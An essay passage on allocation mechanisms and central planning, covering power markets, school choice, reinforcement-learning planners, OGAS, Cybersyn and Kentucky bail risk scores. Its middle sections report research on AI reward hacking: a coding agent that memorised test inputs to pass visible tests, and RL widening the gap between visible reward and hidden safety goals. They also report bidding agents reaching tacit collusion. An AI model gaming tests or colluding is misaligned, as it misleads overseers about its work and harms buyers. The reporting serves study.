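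Each of the main rules against this conduct covers a different part of it. When a station faces too little competition, the operator can replace its offer with an estimate of its costs. That would not stop the owner in the example, who already offers power at cost, but a duty to offer all available power would. The owner could then claim that part of the station had broken down, so the operator also needs inspections and penalties for false reports. FERC's general ban on manipulation covers schemes that nobody foresaw when writing the detailed rules.

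Penalties have to exceed the profit to deter anyone. JPMorgan paid back $125 million in profits and paid a $285 million penalty. If those profits were its whole gain, a bank considering the same scheme would expect to lose money only if it put the chance of being caught above about 30%. Timing also matters. California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) credits the grid operator's monitoring with detecting the strategies and helping to return $124 million to Californian customers. The monitors spotted the bidding in January 2011, according to Electricity Forum's copy of the statement. FERC's findings cover conduct for almost two years after that, in a market whose program runs every few minutes.

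### Conditions that are hard to copy

These systems allocate unusually simple things. A pupil takes one seat, a truckload has a known weight, and a meter records how much power a station delivers. Everyone can also agree on whether an allocation is possible. A programme that allocates social care must define what it is giving out before anyone can rank it or bid for it, and that definition will leave things out.

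Prendergast thinks the artificial currency worked partly because food arrives every day and food banks expect to be bidding for years. A food bank that loses today can save its shares for next week, but saving doesn't help someone who needs a hospital bed tonight.

An honest ranking can also be ill-informed. Che and colleagues describe a study of New York families who reapplied after their first school assignment. More than 70% reversed their original order, mostly because they had learned more about the schools. Another New York study found that, after adjusting for which pupils attended each school, parents' rankings were unrelated to how well the schools taught. Schools there can become popular by attracting high-achieving pupils without teaching any better, so schools' incentives remain a problem even if every family ranks honestly.

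### When software does the bidding

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that power companies and other market participants are increasingly experimenting with bidding software that learns. The paper examines whether such software could arrive at tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

The four owners with 15 MW each show how this could happen. If one of them holds back 3 MW, the price stays at $50 and its profit falls from $450 to $360. If all four do, the price rises to $80 and each earns $720. None of them then gains by returning to honest offers, because the price would drop back to $50. Human owners might have to talk illegally to coordinate this, whereas programs that adjust their bids every few minutes might arrive at the same result by trial and error.

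*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) reports similar evidence from a simulation in which buyers and sellers traded electricity directly with one another in repeated auctions. When language models did all the bidding, the sellers gradually exploited buyers' lack of better alternatives, and prices rose above the Nash equilibrium, the level at which no bidder could gain by changing only its own bid. Because this was a simulated local market, it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be on a regional grid.

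Under deferred acceptance, a family that acts alone and can rank every school would not get a better result than an honest list gives, even with better software. But better software may well help a seller in an electricity market do better than it would by bidding honestly, so the market's operator can't assume that a rule that worked with human bidders will keep working. The operator could test the rule in a simulation where competing bidding programs are rewarded for any profit they make, and look for prices that the power stations' costs don't explain.

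## Handing the allocation to a learning system

Software that learns can also choose the allocation itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries decisions, gets a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards those that earn higher rewards. Its designers need to know how to score a plan, but they don't need to know what a good one looks like. Such a program might find an arrangement that no official had thought of. It might also optimise the institution's existing metrics far past the point where officials would have stopped.

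### Pushing a bad measure too far

Suppose a hospital has 10 million to divide between operations (x) and aftercare (y). The value to patients is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra million spent on either does less good than the last. The hospital's performance measure counts only operations.

| Operations | Aftercare | Value to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
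| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |

Managers who pursue the measure half-heartedly might move from an even split to 6 and 4, which would barely harm patients. A program that maximises the measure will continue to 9 and 1, then to 9.9 and 0.1, and the value keeps falling as aftercare approaches zero. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI rewards to people writing contracts, who also can't put everything they want into enforceable terms.

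A trial might not reveal the problem, because it would look like a success if it ended early. If the hospital starts with a split of 2 and 8, spending more on operations helps patients until the split is even. Going further reduces that benefit, but patients are no worse off than at the start until the split reaches 8 and 2.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people value several features of the world and always want more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing at once. The system's objective counts only some of these features. They prove that, for any level of value, however low, fully optimising this objective will end at or below it, provided that a neglected feature can fall far enough.

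The proof assumes that value and resource use both rise continuously with every feature. It also assumes that the possible outcomes above any given level of value form a compact set, meaning roughly that a large enough change in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second assumption matters a lot, because if the value to patients were x + y, spending all 10 million on operations would be as good as an even split, and a measure that ignored aftercare would do no harm.

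The theorem describes where optimisation ends if nothing stops it. If a rule guarantees aftercare at least 4 million, the worst split the program can choose is 4 million for aftercare and 6 million elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the system can do good if it leaves the uncounted features as they were, or if people revise its objective before it has moved too far. But a hospital can protect aftercare only if someone has noticed that the measure omits it.

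### Flawed rewards in current models

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was for. It is convenient to measure in coding agents, which are language models that write and test software with little supervision. Developers often judge an agent's work by whether it passes a set of tests, which is a proxy for whether the software works.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a simple file reader to a whole operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that used the features together. Nearly all the programs passed the visible tests, but they often scored much lower on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Among the worst runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points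 for every tenfold increase in program size.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, but giving an agent more attempts did not reliably close them, and the worst cases often got worse. So the answer to whether a more capable optimiser does more harm depends on what "capable" means. An agent that is better at building what the customer described needs fewer tricks to pass the tests. Extra attempts also give an agent more chances to find a trick. (The gap overstates deliberate cheating, because an agent that tries honestly and fails at a hard task gets the same score.)

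The evidence on training agrees with the evidence on extra attempts. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan, 2026) turned a set of classic safety puzzles into text, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety goal. Before any further training, models scored well on the visible reward and worse on the hidden goal. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap, because the models were already competent enough to settle on behaviour that earned reward before finding a safer alternative.

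*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, reports a comparison of two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model with extra reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the other. The review calls this suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale, which seems right for a single family of models.

Even a small error in the reward can lead a system to favour a step towards the goal over the goal itself. Suppose a job centre's program earns 20 points when a client finds work and, by mistake, 1 point for every week a client spends on a training course. After placing someone, it has to wait about 50 weeks for the next suitable client. Placing people then earns about 0.4 points a week, while keeping one client on a course indefinitely earns 1 point a week. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that slightly rewarding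 a step towards the goal can make the best-scoring policy stop at that step. Institutions often reward such steps, partly because course attendance is easier to measure than people's careers.

Combining several imperfect rewards may be safer than using one, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why it can reduce reward hacking. In the hospital, adding a measure of aftercare would help a great deal, but using ten different measures of operations would not.

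### Taxes set by trial and error

The best-known attempt to let a learning system design policy is the AI Economist, a project at the software company Salesforce. Its planner set income tax rates in a simulated economy, and the researchers compared it with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, give the formula as

tax rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

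This is the rate on the next coin that someone at a given income earns. G is the weight society puts on extra money for people above that income, and a describes how quickly high incomes become rarer as income rises. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly people cut their earnings when they keep less of each extra coin. If G is 0.25, a is 1.5 and e is 0.5, the rate is 0.75/1.5, or 50%. If e is 1 instead, the rate falls to 33%.

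*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a small simulated world in which workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Each worker is a learning program that tries to earn as much as it can for as little work as possible. The planner, which also learns, changes the tax rates at the start of each simulated year and shares the revenue equally among the workers. Training can become unstable because the workers adapt to the taxes while the planner adapts to the workers. The researchers therefore exposed the workers to random taxes early in training, so that they could respond sensibly to almost any rate before the planner began to optimise.

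In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as Saez. In the more complex world it did better:

| Number of workers | Gain in welfare, weighted towards low earners | Gain in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The planner gained by accounting for how one person's response to tax affects others, whereas the Saez formula treats each person's response as independent. When the planner raised the tax on the most skilled builder, that builder bought less wood and stone, the price of both fell, and the poorer gatherers lost income too.

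Its schedule also created a new way to avoid tax, because rates were higher on middle incomes than on those above or below. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the rate is 10% on the first 40 coins, 60% on the next 120 and 10% on anything above. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 152 in tax, but one who earns 320 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 92. The simulated high earners learned to shift their income between years in this way, but did not do so under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income. The planner's schedule still performed better than the federal one, because the planner had learned its taxes while the workers were learning to avoid them.

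Real people can do things that the simulated workers could not, such as emigrate or hide income. Zheng and colleagues said that the results were not ready for use in real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the planner's advantage depends on how welfare is defined and on people responding only in ways the simulation includes. In an earlier paper, also called *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues tested the planner with people recruited online. In simulation, the planner had improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16%. With people, its balance was only similar to the formula's, although it did better on a measure that favours low earners.

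Karten and colleagues have since replaced the learning programs with language models. They gave 100 simulated workers jobs, incomes and opinions based on American census data, and a language model proposed the taxes. The paper's abstract reports an improvement on Saez, but its introduction claims only similar welfare. The planner reached 90% of the best welfare the researchers found when the tax year lasted 128 steps, compared with 62% when it lasted 8. Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to new taxes, so a planner that moved sooner was judging each tax before they had finished responding to it. The 8-step runs were also much shorter overall, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

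### A rule that players voted for

Salesforce's researchers had to define welfare before they could maximise it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a planner to win votes instead (*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each round, players chose how many of their coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%, and a planner then divided the fund among them.

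Suppose one player has 10 coins and the other three have 2 each. The richer player contributes 5 and the others contribute everything, and these 11 coins grow to 17.6. Three rules, each associated with a different political philosophy, divide the 17.6 coins as follows.

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
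| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each of the three rules has a drawback. Equal shares let people keep their coins and still benefit from what others contribute. The second rule preserves the original inequality. Under the third, the richer player puts in 5 coins and gets 2.5 back, so they have little reason to contribute.

Training the planner required far too many games to use live players, so the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They trained the planner on these simulated players, then tested it on new people. It learned a variant of the third rule that paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half their coins. In head-to-head votes, it won 66% against equal shares, 61% against the second rule and 55% against the third, though it had no reliable lead over the third rule when the starting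 inequality was greatest. It also won 63% of votes against people whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid for each vote they won.

A second planner was trained on simulated players that maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. It favoured the three poorer players, who held most of the votes, over the richer one. This failed with real people because the richer player soon stopped contributing, and everybody lost out. Most participants (57%) preferred the planner trained on simulated players that imitated people. How well a planner's discoveries work depends on how accurately it models the people who will respond to them, and an agency's records may be a poor guide to how people would behave under rules the agency has never tried.

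Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a planner trained to win votes could sacrifice a minority. They present the method as a way to design policies for elected representatives to consider, and say it does not support "AI government".

### Lending from a common pool

In a later game, the planner could destroy the economy by giving out too much. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave a planner a pool of 200 units to share among four players in each round. Players could keep what they received or return some of it, and whatever they returned grew by 40%. If the planner handed out all 200 and the players returned 143, the pool refilled and they kept 57. If they returned much less, the pool shrank, and an empty pool never recovered.

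Equal shares usually led to collapse, because players could keep everything and still receive as much as anyone else. Sharing in proportion to what each player had last returned kept 60% of games going to the end, but never with all four players still taking part, because anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round and so had nothing to return.

The researchers trained the planner to maximise the total that players kept. With new human players, that total was about two and a half times the total under the proportional rule, and inequality was lower. When players returned too little, the planner cut them off, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It shared the pool more equally when the pool was full and more strictly when the pool was low. About 36% of its games ended with all four players still taking part.

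*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes a simple rule that the researchers then wrote to copy the planner's main behaviour. The rule shares a fraction of the pool equally, given by (pool/200)²², and divides the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. It therefore shares all of a full pool of 200 equally, but only about a third of a pool of 190 and about a tenth of a pool of 180.

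Players earned as much in total under this rule as under the original planner, with less inequality. A retrained planner later produced higher earnings than the rule, but again with more inequality. Players still clearly preferred the rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. An institution may therefore be able to use a learning system to discover an arrangement, then write it down and switch the system off.

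There was also some evidence on whether people learn to exploit such a planner. Groups that played three games in a row under the retrained planner kept more each time, while groups under the proportional rule kept less. This is encouraging, but three games for small sums are a weak test compared with years of dealing with a tax office. All four players also drew on a single pool, whereas *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the harder case where people exchange resources only with their neighbours.

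The tax, voting and lending experiments show that a learning system can find good rules that its designers had not thought of. But the researchers built each game from scratch and chose an objective close to what they wanted. None of the planners had to meet an agency's existing targets. The hospital would be in a similar position if it had told its program to maximise ln x + ln y. A more powerful program would then get closer to the even split.

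### Language models as allocators

An agency could ask a general-purpose language model to decide who gets what, instead of training a system to do it. The agency would not have to write down an exact objective, so the model's own tendencies would matter more.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as allocators. In each simulation, the model distributed a series of reading and mathematics questions among 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of very different ability. Receiving a question counted as a benefit, like an offer of work. Efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to their cost. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it was 1 if every recipient got the same number of questions. The overall score was fairness multiplied by efficiency.

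| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.96 | 39 | 36.5 |
| Choose among the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 54 | 30.1 |
| Choose at random | 0.82 | 34 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are utilitarian, meaning that they favour total output over equality. It would be fairer to say that the models leaned towards efficiency but weren't very good at achieving it. They spread the questions much less evenly than chance would have, but a simple rule that pursued efficiency was far more efficient than any of them, and choosing at random beat 15 of the 20 on the overall score.

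Each recipient started with a public rating of its general ability. The models performed poorly partly because several that do well on ordinary rankings kept relying on these ratings after the recipients' results had shown them to be a poor guide. A model that reads an agency's files could likewise inherit and rely on old assessments of the agency's clients.

Changing the prompt changed the allocations considerably. Promising the models a reward for equality, or threatening a penalty for inequality, raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency. Appeals to fairness as a value had less effect. Asking for shorter explanations, which an agency might do to save money, cut the best model's fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. Even with promises or threats, none of the ten models tested shared the questions as evenly as random choice would have.

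*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar leaning when models divided indivisible goods. They put efficiency first and rarely chose the division with the least inequality, which people often prefer. GPT-4o came closer to human preferences when it picked from a list of options, and it was the most consistent of the models at adopting values that the researchers assigned.

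Models seem to judge an allocation differently when they are one of the recipients. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were one of four pirates sharing treasure, and asked whether their own share was acceptable. In one example, the pirate valued the whole treasure at $236 and its own share at $73, more than a quarter of the total. The models were stricter than the 150 people who had answered the same questions, and more inclined to insist that nobody else's share look better than their own. Their answers matched the corresponding person's 55% to 67% of the time, and larger models did no better than small ones. A perfect match was impossible because people also disagree with one another.

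These studies used different models and tasks, so they don't prove that a single model would favour efficiency as a planner and strict fairness as a recipient. But Han and colleagues also found that, within one set of models, the standard of fairness a model used depended more on the wording of the question than on the division itself. An agency should be wary of assuming that a model will apply one stable view of fairness to every case.

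### Whose values the model brings

A general model is trained before the agency adopts it, so it may have values that neither the agency nor its clients chose. The leaderboard offers some evidence of this. All 20 models did the same task under the same basic instructions, yet their fairness scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.64. OpenAI's six models all scored between 0.42 and 0.49, and DeepSeek's three scored between 0.52 and 0.59. An agency that changed supplier could therefore change who gets help without anyone deciding to.

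This doesn't show that the developers intended the difference. It could come from the training data, from how much a model relies on first impressions, or from differences in skill. The recipients were also programs answering questions, which are very different from families applying for housing. A better test would give models from several developers the same real case files and written policy, and check whether their decisions still differed by developer.

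Retraining a model on the agency's own judgements may not remove the problem. Han and colleagues retrained two models on the human answers to the pirate questions. The models mostly learned to give the most common answer instead of reflecting the range of human views, perhaps because there were too few examples. An agency with a few thousand past decisions might well get the same result, and would also teach the model any biases in those decisions.

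Updating the model carries a similar risk. Between two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model, fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.53 while efficiency rose. An agency should keep a fixed set of past cases, run every new version on them before adopting it, and treat any shift in who gets help as a policy change that needs approval. For many programmes it would be simpler to have the model summarise the files and a written rule divide the money. In the leaderboard's test, a one-sentence rule scored higher than all 20 models.

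## Getting the system used as designed

A central optimiser needs an organisation to install it, supply its data and act on its results, and this is often the organisation it is meant to change. Officials there can refuse the system, keep only the parts that suit them, or accept it and then overrule its recommendations. Soviet and Chilean officials responded in broadly these ways to two plans for managing a national economy by computer. Kentucky's courts are a smaller but much better measured case.

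### One network for the whole economy

In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, began designing a computer network to manage the Soviet economy. It became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "all-state automated system". Glushkov believed that the economy had grown too big to manage on paper. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, he estimated in the mid-1970s that managing it properly took about 10¹⁶ calculations a year. One person without a machine could do about a million a year, so the work would have needed 10 billion people, roughly 40 times the Soviet population.

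The network was to have three levels: a computer centre in Moscow, one or two hundred centres in other large cities, and up to 20,000 local ones in factories and offices. Any authorised user would be able to look up data held anywhere in the network. Mathematical models would use the data to help plan production. Glushkov also wanted to include electronic money, but the president of the Academy of Sciences persuaded him to leave it out because it would cause too much argument.

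Most of the inside account comes from Glushkov, who recorded his memories in hospital in January 1982, shortly before he died. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* reprints long passages. They are vivid but one-sided, and nearly everyone who opposed the project comes across as foolish or self-interested.

Glushkov had good reason to expect opposition. In 1959 an army engineer, Anatoly Kitov, had proposed that the armed forces and civilian planners share a network of military computer centres. Kitov's report also criticised the Defence Ministry for neglecting computers, and he lost his party membership and his job.

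Glushkov started with much better support. Alexei Kosygin, soon to be prime minister, put him in charge of a commission and let him sit in any minister's office to watch how decisions were made. In 1963 alone he visited at least 100 factories, mines, farms and other sites. So his main problem was probably not a lack of knowledge about how the economy worked.

### Eight years of revisions

The commission removed the whole economic part of the plan in 1964 and kept the network. Officials had the removed material destroyed, and Glushkov's institute could not keep a copy.

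One of the main opponents of OGAS was Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration, who had dismissed Kantorovich's planning methods 20 years earlier. The system would have let other agencies get economic data without going through his. Starovsky replied that Lenin had founded the statistical service and that it was doing its job well. The government then gave the project to Starovsky's agency to revise.

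The agency spent two years on the project. Its staff counted the reports and letters that reached two remote offices, in Archangelsk and Nukus, and calculated how fast a computer would have to be to process them. Glushkov complained that they had started "from what already existed". They had designed a faster way to process the old paperwork, including any useless or false figures in it.

Another commission rejected this version, and the job passed to the planners at Gosplan. By 1968 Gosplan had produced no design, only a draft decree under which each ministry would build its own system and the systems would somehow merge later. Glushkov called the result a soup of mismatched bits.

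The government returned to Glushkov's plan when it learned that the Americans were about to connect computers in different cities through ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. This time he asked for a new state committee to run the project, with 10 to 15 research institutes under it. He recalled that everyone on the preparatory commission agreed except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, met on 1 October 1970 without its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who was in Baku, or Kosygin, who was at a funeral in Egypt. Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer played music whenever a hen laid an egg. He said the country should automate its poultry farms first and think about national systems afterwards.

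The Politburo accepted a weaker alternative. The new committee became a department of an existing one, and the government would still build a network of computer centres, but without the economic models. Mikhail Suslov, who was chairing, admitted that they might be making a mistake, but thought such a revolutionary change would be too difficult for the moment.

### Complying on paper

Individual factory directors were more welcoming. The director of a television factory in Lvov heard Glushkov lecture in 1965 and offered to try a control system there. A team of 15 moved to the city and had it working in about two years.

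Copying a system to other factories was harder. Glushkov's institute designed a standard version, based on a radio plant in Kuntsevo, and got orders signed requiring 600 systems in nine ministries to follow it. Glushkov says in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* that most of these ministries already had their own designs, so they named those "Kuntsevo" and carried on as before. Only the Ministry of Machine Building, which had started later and had less to give up, really adopted the standard. At least 50 of its large plants got the system, and Glushkov thought the ministry soon caught up with the others and in many ways overtook them.

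A ministry's own system could help the ministry without changing the old incentives. Suppose a tractor ministry's computer shows 500 spare engines while a bus ministry is 500 short. With separate systems, the tractor ministry can keep the engines in case its own suppliers fail next month. On a shared network, the bus ministry could see the engines and ask for them. The historian Benjamin Peters, quoted by P2P Foundation, says that by the 1980s OGAS had become a patchwork of local factory systems that could not communicate with one another.

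### Rivalry, price and machines

Peters, who wrote the main English-language history of the project, blames its failure mostly on infighting between institutions. In his account, Garbuzov feared that a project associated with the Central Statistical Administration would take power from the Finance Ministry. Glushkov's memoir complicates this, because Starovsky was against the project too. But the two men could easily have had different reasons. Starovsky stood to lose his agency's hold on the data, while Garbuzov stood to lose his ministry's influence over government spending.

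The Cosmos Institute favours a simpler explanation, that the leaders balked at a cost of more than a trillion dollars in today's money. That figure is probably too high. P2P Foundation reproduces an estimate that Glushkov wanted at least 100 billion roubles, or about $850 billion in 2016 money. But in the memoir, he expected the system to earn 100 billion roubles over 15 years and to cost 20 billion, or about $170 billion at the same exchange rate.

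Even 20 billion roubles was an enormous sum, and Glushkov told Kosygin that the project would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined. He promised that the first 5 billion would pay for itself within five years, but Kosygin had no way to check this. A group of economists offered a rival reform that would judge firms mainly by their sales, and said it would cost no more than the paper for the decree. A sensible prime minister might have chosen their reform because it was cheaper, without caring which ministry won.

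Cost explains the delays better than it explains the cuts. In 1964 and again in 1970, officials removed the economic models but kept the network, which was the expensive part. If they had mainly wanted to save money, they could have kept the models and tried them on a few existing machines. However, approving the network did not itself cost anything, and the government never properly funded it.

*The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet*, by the historian Slava Gerovitch (Baltic Worlds, 2009), describes a severe shortage of computers. In 1968 there were nine in all of Lithuania. The republic had a little over 1% of the Soviet population, so its share of the 20,000 local centres would have been more than 200. The Moscow institute responsible for computer planning got its first machine in 1967 and had to keep it in a school. When President Kennedy's former science adviser visited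 in 1964, the only modern automated production facility he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, rejects technological backwardness as the cause of the failure of Glushkov's network because the Soviet military had working networks. This shows that Soviet engineers could build a network, though not that they could build one with 20,000 sites. But Glushkov had allowed decades for construction, so a shortage in 1968 need not have been fatal.

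The rivalry was also partly responsible for the shortage. In the mid-1960s civilian economists asked the Defence Ministry to share the network it was building. Gerovitch quotes the ministry's reply, which was that the military got all the money it asked for, the economists got none, and "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The ministry had good reason to refuse, because its budget would not grow if civilian planning improved.

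Rivalry therefore seems to best explain the changes to the design, while cost and the lack of machines help explain why the project was easy to postpone. Some people also opposed the project on principle, including liberals who thought it would centralise too much.

It is less clear whether OGAS could have succeeded with better management. Graham (2016), reviewing Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, argues that the rivalry was built into the Soviet system. Officials could not compete for wealth, so they competed for prestige and influence. In Graham's view, a plan that needed all of them to cooperate was bound to fail. This goes a little too far, since the space programme also needed many institutions to cooperate, and it succeeded. But Glushkov noted that the leaders of the space and nuclear programmes could take their problems straight to a Politburo member, and that he had no such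 contact.

A deeper difficulty was that the scientists hoped to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined", as Gerovitch puts it in a sentence quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020). A finished OGAS would have made it harder for ministries to keep data from one another. But it would not by itself have given factory managers a reason to report spare capacity, because their bonuses would still have depended on the plan.

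### Chile's telex machines

Chile's attempt was cheaper and got further. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old manager at the state development agency, CORFO, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer. President Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over factories and needed a way to manage them. The resulting project, Cybersyn, aimed to "rationalise and democratise" planning, in the words of the New East Digital Archive.

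Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) is the standard history of the project. Chile had very few computers, so the team connected factories to Santiago with telex machines, which send typed messages over a wire. The previous government had bought several hundred of these machines and left them in storage. Factories reported a few figures, such as output, raw material stocks and the share of workers absent, and a mainframe in Santiago processed them.

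Beer wanted to compare very different factories on one scale, so the system turned each figure into ratios. Suppose a textile mill produces 60 tons of cloth in a week. It could produce 80 with its present machines and supplies, and 100 if the government removed its bottlenecks.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity: actual output against what is possible now | 60/80 | 0.75 |
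| Latency: what is possible now against what could be possible | 80/100 | 0.80 |
| Performance: the two multiplied together | 0.75 × 0.80 | 0.60 |

A low first ratio suggests a problem inside the mill, while a low second ratio suggests that the mill needs investment. A manager can also inflate the first ratio by understating what the mill can produce. Claiming that it could produce only 65 tons would raise its productivity to 0.92, but its performance would stay at 0.60 unless the manager also understated its potential output.

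The software, Cyberstride, looked for changes in these ratios. Each new figure might be ordinary variation, a one-off blip, a jump to a new level or the start of a trend. Cyberstride used a new statistical method to estimate the probability of each and update it as more figures arrived. If the mill's productivity fell from 0.75 to 0.60 for one day and then recovered, the method would treat the fall as a blip. If productivity stayed at 0.60, the probability of a lasting change would rise until the software raised an alarm.

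The alarm went first to the factory. Its managers had a set time to solve the problem, and the next level up learned of it only if they failed. If that level failed too, the alarm went higher and could eventually reach CORFO. This rule was an unusual attempt to write a limit on central power into the software. Beer meant it to protect local freedom by keeping the centre out of problems that people on the spot could handle.

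The rule also gave managers a reason to fix problems quickly, or just to report that they were fixed. Whoever set the time limit had a large influence on how many problems were escalated. A manager given a week to find a spare part could solve most problems alone, but a one-day limit would have sent nearly all of them to senior management.

### Who took part

Beer intended workers to help decide what the system should measure. They would work with engineers to draw a diagram of how their factory operated and pick the points that mattered most. But Medina found that in practice the engineers usually talked to managers and technical staff. Some engineers assumed that workers had little to add.

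This happened without any sabotage. The engineers were short of time, they had trained with people like the managers, and they could leave the workers out without any part of the project failing. Most of the indicators they ended up with were ones management would have chosen anyway.

The most famous part of Cybersyn is its operations room, with seven futuristic chairs and screens on the walls. It was a working prototype by early 1973, but the government never ran the economy from it.

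The telex network proved most useful. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government and threatened to cut off supplies of food and fuel. Flores set up a command centre, and officials used the telexes to find out where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks were still running. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. Some members of the government credited it with helping them survive the strike.

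During the strike, people read messages and made decisions with little use of Cyberstride's forecasts or the rules for passing on alarms. The crisis made fast communication with the centre much more valuable but did little to advance the plan to let factories solve their own problems.

Cybersyn grew after that. By May 1973 the project had at least partly connected about a quarter of the nationalised firms, which earned half of the sector's revenue. But in a paper for the team that April, Beer complained that officials were taking the tools they liked and leaving out the change in management that the tools were for. He warned that the same tools could be used for oppression. On 11 September 1973 a military coup overthrew Allende, and the new regime soon abandoned the project.

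Less than two years passed between Beer's first visit, in November 1971, and the coup. In that time, Cybersyn showed that a poor country could build such a network quickly and that it was worth having in an emergency. But the trial was far too short to tell whether the system raised production. Inflation, shortages and political conflict were affecting production at the same time, and there was no similar group of factories without the system for comparison. The trial also provides very little evidence about gaming, because managers had hardly begun to learn which numbers mattered. Soviet managers took years to develop their most effective ways of gaming the system they worked under.

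### Kentucky's judges

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The score came from a points checklist covering things like past convictions and missed court dates. Judges were supposed to release defendants with low or moderate scores without requiring money, but they could do otherwise if they gave a reason, even one only a few words long.

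Megan Stevenson examined the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases. At first, judges released many more people without money bail, but the total number released rose only a little, partly because some of these defendants would have paid bail and gone home anyway. Over the next few years, judges moved back towards their old habits.

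If judges had always followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released without paying at their first bail decision. In practice, 29% were. Failures to appear in court and crime by people awaiting trial both rose slightly. The simulation of New York's bail decisions had projected far better results, but it assumed that the model made the decisions. Kentucky's checklist was also much cruder than the New York model, which may explain part of the gap.

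The scores did not narrow the racial gap either. Judges in rural counties, where most defendants were white, changed their practice more than city judges did. An invented example shows how this alone can open a gap. Suppose a rural county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, a city has 50 of each, and judges in both places release half of each group. After the reform, the rural judges release 70% of each group and the city judges 55%, so across both places about 65% of white defendants and 58% of Black defendants are released.

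| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 of 140 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| After | 90.5 of 140 (65%) | 34.5 of 60 (58%) |

In this example, nobody treats two defendants in the same court differently because of race. Both groups gain, but white defendants gain more because more of them live where judges accepted the reform.

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright compared Kentucky defendants with the same risk level and similar cases. Judges were more likely to reject the recommendation of release for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants. A moderate score gives judges more room to decide that someone is an exception, and these judges used that room unevenly. An audit of the checklist would not have found this disparity, because it arose after the checklist had produced the score.

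### Overriding the score

The legislature had decided that most low-risk people should go home, but the judges kept finding reasons to jail them. They had an incentive to do so, which the 2011 law left in place. A judge may end up in the news if someone they release commits a serious crime, but will almost never hear about it if they jail someone needlessly.

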